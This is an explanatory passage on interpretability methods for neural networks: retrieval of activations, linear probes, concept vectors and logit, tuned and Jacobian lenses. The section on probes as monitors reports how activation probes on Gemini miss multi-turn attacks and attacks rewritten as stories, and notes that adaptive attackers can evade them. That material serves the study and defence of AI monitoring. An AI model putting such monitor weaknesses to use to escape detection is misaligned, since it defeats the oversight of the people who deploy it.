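Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, leave the searching to a second language model. This agent has to work out what an activation from Google's Gemma 2 contains without seeing the text that produced it. It can search a store of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. To find the main concepts in an activation, it works as follows:

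1. Retrieve the nearest neighbours and read the text around them.
2. Form a hypothesis about what they share, such as music.
3. Build a direction for the hypothesis by averaging the activations that fit it and, where possible, subtracting the average of some that don't.
4. Project the direction out of the original activation, which means removing the part that lies along it.
5. Search again with what is left. If the results are no longer about music, accept the concept and look for the next one. Otherwise, build a better direction.

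Projecting out a strong concept makes it possible to find weaker ones. In the earlier example, u is the direction for French and w is the direction for formal text. The cosine similarity of h is 0.82 with u and 0.41 with w, so the first search would return mainly French text. Removing the French part leaves (1, −1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0 with u and 0.71 with w, so the next search would return formal text.

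Balasubramanian and Feizi compare their method, HARP, with two methods that need training. One uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the other is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the first test, each method was used to list five concepts in the average activation of a short passage from Wikipedia or from a summary of a US bill. HARP's lists scored 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for how well they covered the passage. The table gives the results of three further tests.

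| Test | Did HARP search the store? | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the secret word that a model has learned to hint at but not say | Yes, once | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Tell whether a model assumes that the user is male or female | No | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Detect a named concept | No | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Detect a named concept among texts on related topics that avoid it | No | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

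In the last two rows, the score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random ranking would give 0.5. For secret words, a closely related guess such as "music" for "song" also counted as correct.

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that trained methods don't yet extract much beyond what someone could find by searching the methods' training data. Only part of their evidence bears on this. For the gender and named-concept tests, the agent wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept and built a direction from their activations, so those results are evidence for simple probes rather than retrieval. The agent did rely on retrieval for secret words, but there the oracle did better, even though Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that HARP is better at eliciting secrets. Still, a single search with no training reached 73%, which is impressive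 and suggests that much of the oracle's success on this task could come from something like lookup.

HARP also keeps the retrieved texts, the directions and a log of each step, so a person can check how the agent reached its answer. However, each question takes several calls to a language model. The agent's tools also work only with directions and combinations of them, so they would miss a property like the earlier example of two units having the same sign.

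### When close neighbours mislead

The best layer to search isn't always the matching one. In one of the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, the nearest text activations to image tokens entering the language model came mostly from layer 8. A search limited to matching layers would have missed them.

The collection also matters, and its coverage may matter more than its size. When Krojer and colleagues kept only 1% of their stored activations, the share of interpretable image tokens in three models fell from 72% to 67%. But HARP did poorly on the US bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to its collection. They could tell what was missing because they knew what the test passages were about, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar activation might not be able to.

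Rare items are a particular problem. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) searched an archive of 137 cases covering 12 types of tumour. Their main scores, 69.0% to 76.6% depending on the network, cover only the five types with at least ten cases. They leave out the seven rarer types, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with.

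A few units can also dominate the similarity. Suppose our activations have a fifth unit whose value is always 100. The activations (2, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 3, 0, 0), which had a similarity of 0, become (2, 0, 1, −1, 100) and (0, 3, 0, 0, 100). Their similarity rises to 0.999.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this problem in all four language models they tested. In one layer of XLNet, random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.98, and a single unit out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of it. In BERT's second-to-last layer, removing one unit almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar. Yet setting the dominant units to zero didn't affect the models' predictions to the same degree, so cosine similarity was a poor guide to what the models used.

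Some newer models also have extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in models such as Llama-3-8B. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), extreme values occur in fixed units, mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes a similar effect in image networks, where it makes tokens from unrelated pictures look alike.

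The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's average over the collection and divide by its standard deviation. In the example with the fifth unit, subtracting the average of 100 alone brings the similarity back to 0. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the full adjustment brought similarities closer to human judgements. HARP also subtracts the average, and before each search it removes the ten directions along which the stored activations vary most. Measuring the similarity of random pairs first also helps, because a neighbour at 0.95 is unremarkable if random pairs average 0.98.

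Even with these corrections, the similarity scores may not mean what a person would expect. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosine similarity in BERT underestimates how similar people judge common words to be. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that the similarities can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, and they suspect related problems in deep networks.

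Neighbours may also share only their surface form. HARP's agent can exclude punctuation and words like "the" from its results, because these otherwise crowd out more informative matches. According to the agent's instructions, several neighbours may also be near-copies from one document. In SMILY, moving the "fused glands" slider to its maximum sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that looked like heavily fused glands.

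A slide's appearance can depend on the hospital as well as the disease, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that current networks are not robust to this variation. If a search returns slides that share the query's diagnosis and hospital, either could explain the match. To find out which, one can check whether the query is closer to slides of the same disease from other hospitals or to slides of other diseases from the same hospital.

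## Testing one named concept with a probe

Someone who already has a property in mind, such as a diagnosis, can test for it by training a probe to predict it from activations. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers used it then to check whether they could read properties such as sentence length and grammatical category from a layer's activations.

### Fitting a probe

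Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents that a customer's message is a complaint. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the property and decide what counts as an example of it.
2. Collect messages with and without the property, and label each one.
3. Run every message through the network and record its activation at each layer.
4. For each layer, fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
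5. Test the classifier on messages it was not fitted to, including some from another source. If the training messages came from an airline, the test should include some from a bank.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Take the activation from earlier, h = (2, 0, 1, −1), with w = (1, 0, 1, 0) and b = −2. The score is

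1 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) − 2 = 1

and sigmoid(1) = 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the message is a complaint. The weights w are a direction, and the probe measures how far h points along it.

A computer finds w and b by starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a complaint and −ln(1 − p) for anything else. For h, the loss is 0.31 if it came from a complaint and 1.31 otherwise. For each example, the computer adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w and of (y − p) to b, where y is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. If h came from a complaint and the multiple is 0.1, w becomes about (1.05, 0, 1.03, −0.03), b becomes −1.97, and p rises to 0.77. The network's own weights stay fixed.

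With a language model, the researcher also has to decide which tokens' activations to use. Common choices are the last token and the average over all tokens.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means very little. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 units has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can almost always fit 200 examples perfectly, even with random labels. Only its accuracy on new examples can show that it found a pattern, and that pattern may still not be the intended one.

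### A probe for truth that learns the topic

Suppose someone trains a probe for true statements, taking the true examples from a geography book and the false ones from a list of myths about animals. The first unit is 2 for geography and −2 for animals, the third is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the others are zero. Every true training example then gives (2, 0, 1, 0), and every false one gives (−2, 0, −1, 0). If the weights and b start at zero, training produces weights proportional to (2, 0, 1, 0), with b = 0. The table shows the results for w = (2, 0, 1, 0).

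| Statement | Like the training examples? | Activation | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru (true) | Yes | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Whales are fish (false) | Yes | (−2, 0, −1, 0) | −5 | 0.01 |
| Lima is in Norway (false) | No | (2, 0, −1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Whales are mammals (true) | No | (−2, 0, 1, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |

The probe correctly classifies every statement from its two sources and misclassifies the rest with high confidence. Testing it on more statements from the same sources would not reveal the problem. The third unit does represent truth, and training the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of statement would have identified it. The topic would then cancel out, and the weights would be proportional to (0, 0, 1, 0).

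Balancing the topics doesn't rule out other shortcuts. If the false statements all come from adding "not" to true ones, as in "Lima is not in Peru", a probe can score 100% by detecting "not". It will then label the true statement "Lima is not in Norway" as false. True statements in a training set also tend to be widely believed, so a probe trained on them might detect what people commonly accept rather than what is true. One way to check is to test it on popular misconceptions, such as "bats are blind".

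### Checking what the accuracy means

Even with good data, a probe's accuracy may come mostly from what the probe itself learned in training rather than from what the network had learned. In a language model, an activation usually contains enough information to identify its word, so a large enough probe can memorise the right answer for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language network from 2018. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo was not trained on these random labels, so the probe had to memorise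 them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random labels almost as well. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had learned grammar. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control. Using fewer hidden units reduced this memorisation, but dropout, the common technique of randomly switching off units during training, didn't do so reliably.

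Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

If some activations do make memorising easier, the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is a weakness of selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

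A control also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat the second control, so they must have used information besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.

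Two further baselines help establish what the network contributed. The first is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random layers preserve some information about their input, so a probe can often recover something from them, and only the trained network's improvement over this baseline is evidence of learning. The second is a classifier that uses the raw input instead of the activations. If counting words in the messages detects complaints just as well, the probe's accuracy is little evidence about the network.

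The raw-input baseline should be strong. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents, compares classifiers that use the visible text, the activations or both. In two settings, the text-based classifier also uses forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. This comparison can show whether activations improve prediction beyond what a capable reader could get from the same text.

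### Finding a board inside a game-playing network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. There are four possible opening moves, and when they trained another copy without any of the games that began with a particular one, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

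Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by fitting probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and 27% to 29% of the time on an untrained one. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the trained network's best layer, and about 26% of the time on the untrained network. These results suggested that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

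Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. The best accuracy for linear probes rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same improvement, from about 75% to 99.5%.

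The earlier example of two units with the same sign shows why. Suppose one unit is 1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is yours, and another is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the two units have the same sign. A probe with a hidden layer can learn this rule, but a linear probe can't, because no single direction captures it. Linear probes can still recognise empty squares, which would account for most of their 75% accuracy. If half the squares are empty on average, a probe that gets all of those right and guesses the colour of the rest will score 50% + 25% = 75%.

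A network can have a simple representation of something even if a linear probe for it scores low, because the labels may divide the possibilities differently than the network does.

The Othello studies also show that baselines need checking. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes on an untrained network scored no more than 37%. Choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game, without using activations, scored 61.8%, a harder baseline to beat. Probes on Li and colleagues' untrained network had scored more than 70%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

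The original network is tiny by current standards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using a different method. It claims more direct evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the layout of the board.

### Turning examples into concept vectors

The direction that a linear probe finds can be useful in itself. For image networks, researchers call it a concept activation vector and use it in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to investigate how a concept relates to a class. The user defines the concept with pictures. For "striped", they might collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, then fit a linear probe that separates the two. The probe's weights w point towards the striped side. The sliders in the pathology search tool SMILY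 used directions from probes in much the same way.

TCAV then estimates whether moving an activation slightly along w would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". For each zebra photograph, it calculates the gradient g of the zebra score, this time with one entry for each unit, and takes the dot product g · w. If w = (1, 0, 1, 0) and g = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0), the result is 0.7, so a small move toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. If g = (−0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0), the result is −0.3, so the same move would lower it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive result, so three out of four gives a score of 0.75.

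The score counts a tiny increase as much as a large one. Two sets of random photographs will also produce a direction, so users should repeat the procedure with random sets in place of the striped one and check that the real concept gives clearly different scores. They should also check their examples for unintended patterns. If every striped object is a piece of clothing, for example, the vector may point towards fabric. The gradient makes TCAV more informative than probe accuracy alone, but, as with the attribution methods for image networks, it describes only very small changes.

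Fitting a classifier isn't the only way to get a concept vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out several methods side by side. The simplest takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, as HARP's agent did where possible. Another is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which starts with a more flexible predictor and extracts a direction from it:

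1. Fit a predictor that estimates the label of an activation from its similarity to labelled ones.
2. At each training activation, calculate the gradient of the prediction.
3. Multiply every pair of entries in each gradient to form a grid, and average the grids.
4. Use the average grid to give more weight to the directions that affect the prediction, then fit the predictor again.
5. After several rounds, take the direction along which the best predictor's output changes most, which is the principal eigenvector of its grid.

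Suppose a network has two units, and the gradients at two activations are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Multiplying each pair of entries in the first gradient gives a grid with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the second gradient gives rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The average of the two grids has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the prediction depends most on the first unit and the concept vector is (1, 0). Reversing the signs of both gradients would give the same average, so the grid can't show whether the vector should be (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Researchers choose the one that gives higher readings for examples with the concept.

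In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and two colleagues used RFMs to extract vectors for 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and well-known people. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers might use 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies and 100 that don't, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

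UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that extracting a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. At that speed, testing hundreds of concepts is practical. The method needs access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek but not to closed ones such as Claude. It also returns a vector for any set of labels, even a badly chosen one, so getting a vector does not show that it represents the intended concept.

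### Probes as monitors

A language model computes its activations whenever it runs, so adding a probe takes very little extra computation. This makes probes attractive for screening large numbers of requests for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

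Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe calculates w · h for every token and averages the results. This works badly when a short attack is hidden in a long prompt, and some of their test prompts had hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose ten tokens from an attack score 5 each and 90 harmless tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.4, and the probe misses the attack.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one stretch of harmless text in 100,000 scores too high, a prompt with 900,000 such stretches will contain about nine that do. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average for each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and then takes the highest average.

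| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify requests | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first row shows why tests on shifted data matter. The probe caught six out of seven attacks on short prompts but almost none on long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have missed this failure. Training on long prompts also helped, but it took 22 times as much compute.

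Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 78 would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they chose the cut-off for each probe.

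In a cascade, the probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that probes and language models worked better together in most cases, and that probes alone matched or beat language models with about a billion parameters.

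Some studies report that probes beat larger models too. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes on Gemma-3-27B detected harmful content better than GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. Beaglehole and his colleagues found that their concept vectors detected hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than models that judge the output directly. But the language models in the first comparison are now old, and neither result shows how well a probe would work against people trying to evade it.

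The Gemini tests suggest that it might perform badly. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

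### What the labels leave out, and what the network uses

A probe can detect only what its labels define. Radhakrishnan compares looking for one concept with RFMs to "going in with bait for the right species of fish" rather than casting a big net. This targeted search is efficient, but it doesn't show what else the network represents. The Othello network, for example, also represents which discs have just changed colour. Nanda and colleagues' probe for this scored up to 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers found it only because they thought to label it, since labels for the state of the board would not have revealed it. Finding concepts that nobody has named requires a different method, such as a sparse autoencoder.

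The labels also reflect the judgements and mistakes of the people who made them. In the Gemini study, security experts decided whether each request was an attack or a legitimate security question. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labelling errors made the classifiers look worse. A probe trained on labels like these predicts the experts' judgement, which may be wrong about whether a request is dangerous.

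Even when the labels are right, a probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Nanda and colleagues therefore added their "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions to the activations, and the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses those directions, but not that every move depends on them. In the second half of the game, the network often found the correct set of legal moves before the first layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few empty squares are left, the network may have simpler ways to find legal moves. Changing the board directions still changed its moves in late positions, so it may use both the board and a shortcut.

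## Reading a hidden layer through the output vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples of each concept. In a language model, a lens can look for many concepts at once with less work, because the model already has a vector for every token it can produce. The model's last step compares its final activation with these vectors to score possible next tokens. The lens makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer and returns a ranked list of tokens, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

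### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies a hidden activation by the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token. This gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a model has only three tokens and the hidden activation is h = (2, 0, 1, −1).

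| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| dog | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| car | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |

For "cat", the probability is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. A real model also rescales the activation first. Its vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so researchers usually look only at the most probable ones.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in an earlier layer as in the last one. This is plausible near the end of a transformer, where the remaining layers add little to the residual stream, but less plausible early on. Suppose the remaining layers add the first unit's value to the third and fourth units. Then h becomes (2, 0, 3, 1), the logits become 2, −1 and 4, and the model gives "car", which the lens ranked last, a probability of 0.88.

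In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used one prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers less than 58% of the way through the network.

### The tuned lens

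The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a learned map for each layer. The map consists of a matrix and a list of constants, and training adjusts both until readings from that layer match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the example above, the trained map would add the first unit to the third and fourth, and the reading from h would become "car".

A map trained this way predicts the output well but can miss the intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower down the list. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the early layers came almost entirely from the constants. These are the same for every input, so the improvement there reveals almost nothing about the input being inspected.

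### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They build it as follows:

1. Run 1,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model.
2. For each layer and token, calculate how a tiny change in each unit would change every unit of the final activation, both at that token and at all later ones. A grid of such rates is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the grids over all tokens and passages, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
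4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step.

With W for the output matrix and "norm" for the rescaling, the reading is

softmax(W norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every activation unchanged. In our example, J adds the first unit to the third and fourth. Combining J with the output vector for "car" gives the direction (2, 0, 1, 1) in the hidden layer. The dot product of this direction with h is 4, the same logit as before. Each token has its own direction at every layer, so a researcher can also use that direction like a probe to measure a single word.

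Averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on its context. An activation that represents Mars might make "red" more likely in one passage and "rover" in another. Averaging over many passages mostly leaves the effect they share, which is to make the model more likely to output "Mars" at some point.

Including later tokens also matters. Neel Nanda, one of the Othello network researchers, discusses this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" even though that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token score only slightly better than the logit lens in the study's tests.

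Nanda also explains why averaged rates of change avoid the tuned lens's problem. A tiny change is too small to start further processing, so associated ideas mostly stay out of the reading. Suppose m measures how strongly an activation represents Mars, and m is 2 in 1% of passages and 0 in the rest. A later step adds max(0, m − 1) to the score for "red". A trained map can predict that step perfectly by adding 0.5m, so it converts Mars into "red". But a tiny change in m affects the score for "red" only in the 1% of passages where the step is already active, so the average rate of change is just 0.01.

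Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt that required a known intermediate concept. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst. The tuned lens is therefore the best of the three for forecasting the output from an early layer.

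The J-lens doesn't fully solve the problem with early layers. Its readings are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. In the last few layers, the readings turn into predictions of the next token. The layers in between give the most informative readings.

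### How much of an activation the words account for

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has units, so a combination of enough J-lens directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each combination to a few directions, usually no more than 25, and allow only positive amounts of each. The J-space is the set of activations that these combinations can produce, and the J-space part of an activation is its closest match in that set.

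In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active above chance. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did, so the content the model is poised to put into words is a small part of its activity. Only a small fraction of features from a sparse autoencoder aligned with the J-space, and the rest were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping.

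The exact share depends on the method. Concepts without a single-token name count as outside the J-space, so a better vocabulary could raise the share. Variance is also a poor guide to how much a component affects the model's behaviour, because it measures the component's size.

The figure of 25 doesn't mean 25 separate ideas either. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared at any point, and one or two in any single layer. A word in the reading may be an association, so it isn't evidence that the text mentioned it.

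### Changing the words to see what depends on them

The J-lens shows words that the model is disposed to output. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model also uses these words in reasoning it doesn't write out by swapping one word's direction for another's. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

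They then compared the J-space part of a concept's representation with the rest. They averaged activations to get a representation of each concept without the lens, then split it into those two parts. In one test, the model had to name an item it had "thought of", such as a sport. In the other, it answered 90 questions that involved an unspoken step.

| What they swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed as predicted |
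|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concepts | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concepts | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, yet it had far more effect. Even the 28% seems to depend mostly on the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers held the intermediate concept's J-space part at its original value. The naming result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output. The result for two-step questions is more informative, because the intermediate word never appears in the answer.

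Other tasks used the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks, so seeing it there didn't reveal whether the task depended on it.

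A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place. This requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Not finding information in the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

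To test the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for the ten tokens that the intact model ranked most likely to come next. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

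Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely and says the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The experiment was more limited, and the drop on trivia questions complicates the second claim. The procedure also spared only tokens for the next word, so it may have removed words the model was about to use slightly later. That could harm translation and summarising even if they need little silent reasoning.

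### What critics and replications add

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that, in one theory, the human brain uses to make selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is mostly about consciousness, but some of its points affect how to interpret a reading.

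They suspect that the count of 25 concepts is too high because it comes from reading through tokens, and several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. The experiments with word lists, which Anthropic added after their first draft, support this. They also stress that the J-space is a set of directions in units that carry other content too, so nobody can read it by picking out certain units and ignoring the rest.

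Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. Early activations changed roughly in line with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they switched sharply from one country to the other. So a clear "France" in the lens output at a middle layer doesn't rule out an ambiguous input. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider all-or-nothing entry fully demonstrated.

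Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Their results were mixed:

- Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated, both for reading concepts and for swapping them.
- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- For facts with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
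- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests that experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The third result matters most because it leaves open a simpler explanation, that the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be related, so swapping one partly swaps the other. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence that silent reasoning passes through the J-space comes mainly from Claude.

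The LessWrong forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Further checks are now easy to run because *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced free access to J-lens readings for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Building a new lens also takes fairly little text and computing time. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a J-lens built from ten passages beat the other lenses. Nanda's team built one from four passages for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

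### Using a lens in an investigation

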